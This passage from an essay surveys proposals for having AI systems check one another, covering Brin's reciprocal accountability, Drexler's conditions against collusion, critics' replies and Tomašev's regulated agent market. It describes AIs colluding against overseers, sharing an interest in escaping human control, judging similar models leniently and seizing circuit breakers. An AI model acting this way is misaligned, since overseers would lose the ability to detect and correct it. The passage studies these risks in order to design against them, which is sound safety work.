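Some writers think people will eventually be unable to oversee AI directly and will need AIs to restrain each other. The science-fiction writer David Brin calls this reciprocal accountability and presented it as a possible key to safe AI in an interview with the engineering company Jacobs (2023). In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he points out that markets, democracy, science, courts and sport all use fair competition to limit cheating, and argues that nothing else has ever worked.

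Brin would first give the most powerful AIs incentives to become separate individuals, since copies under one company's control can't be true rivals. An AI that exposed a rival's faults would earn more memory, computing power or other resources. One that grew more capable and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, to keep competition fair. Brin expects some AIs to cheat anyway, and he agrees with a reader that competition needs rules and referees.

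Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* describes a future in which people look up and see many great minds arguing vigorously under civil rules and holding each other to account. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports research concluding that nobody can fully control a sufficiently strong AI, but that AIs can influence each other without central control. But influence over an AI is weaker than the power to stop it, and one AI can influence another for the worse.

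Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion among AIs isn't inevitable and that designers can make it very difficult. He was answering the usual objection to mutual checking, that the AIs might side with each other against the people they are supposed to protect. Collusion is harder among many AIs with different histories, knowledge and goals, particularly if a single refusal can ruin the plan. Designers can also limit communication between the AIs and give them separate decisions, with no later rounds in which to reward each other. Drexler adds that good engineering favours most of these conditions anyway, since anyone who wants reliable answers has reason to use several different systems and have others criticise them.

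Critics reply that a group of AIs much more capable than people could understand each other better than people understand any of them. If they would all gain by cooperating, they might find a way that the designers hadn't foreseen. Making them rivals changes their rewards for particular tasks, but they could still share an interest in escaping human control. Similar AIs might predict and trust one another especially easily.

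The chance that a plot goes unreported depends heavily on whether the AIs decide independently. Suppose each of ten AIs has a 20% chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 80%. Similar models can also judge each other leniently without any plot, as the AI judges in Goel and colleagues' study did.

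Drexler has shown that collusion doesn't follow automatically from intelligence, and his critics have given good reasons not to rely on rivalry alone to prevent it. Experiments on current teams can't settle what far more capable systems would do. But Drexler's conditions are a useful test of a design, and many decentralised teams fail it because their agents can all message each other, work together for many rounds and often run on the same model. The shared log that made DeALOG robust against false evidence would also make it easier for agents to coordinate against an overseer. Protecting a team against both false evidence and collusion may require some checkers that can read the full record but can't write to the other agents.

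Brin and Drexler both keep some form of centre, and argue for having AIs check one another under some human authority. Brin wants referees. In Drexler's design, AIs compete to propose and criticise plans, people choose among the plans, and specialised systems monitor the work and report back to people.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a system between competition and central control. They think very capable AI may emerge from many agents trading skills, and they want to govern that market much as regulators govern financial markets. Agents would compete, build reputations and lose deposits for misconduct, while several independent bodies of trained people would have the authority to investigate and intervene. The proposal relies on layers of protection whose failures are mostly unrelated, and nobody has tested it at scale.

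It also needs some central machinery, such as the registry of identities and the circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over this machinery and turn it off or use it as a weapon. They say its governors must remain accountable, but they don't settle how. Dividing the powers would limit the damage from any one takeover. In the shop, one person could hold the power to cancel passwords and an outside firm could keep the record, so that anyone who gained that power couldn't also erase the evidence of using it.
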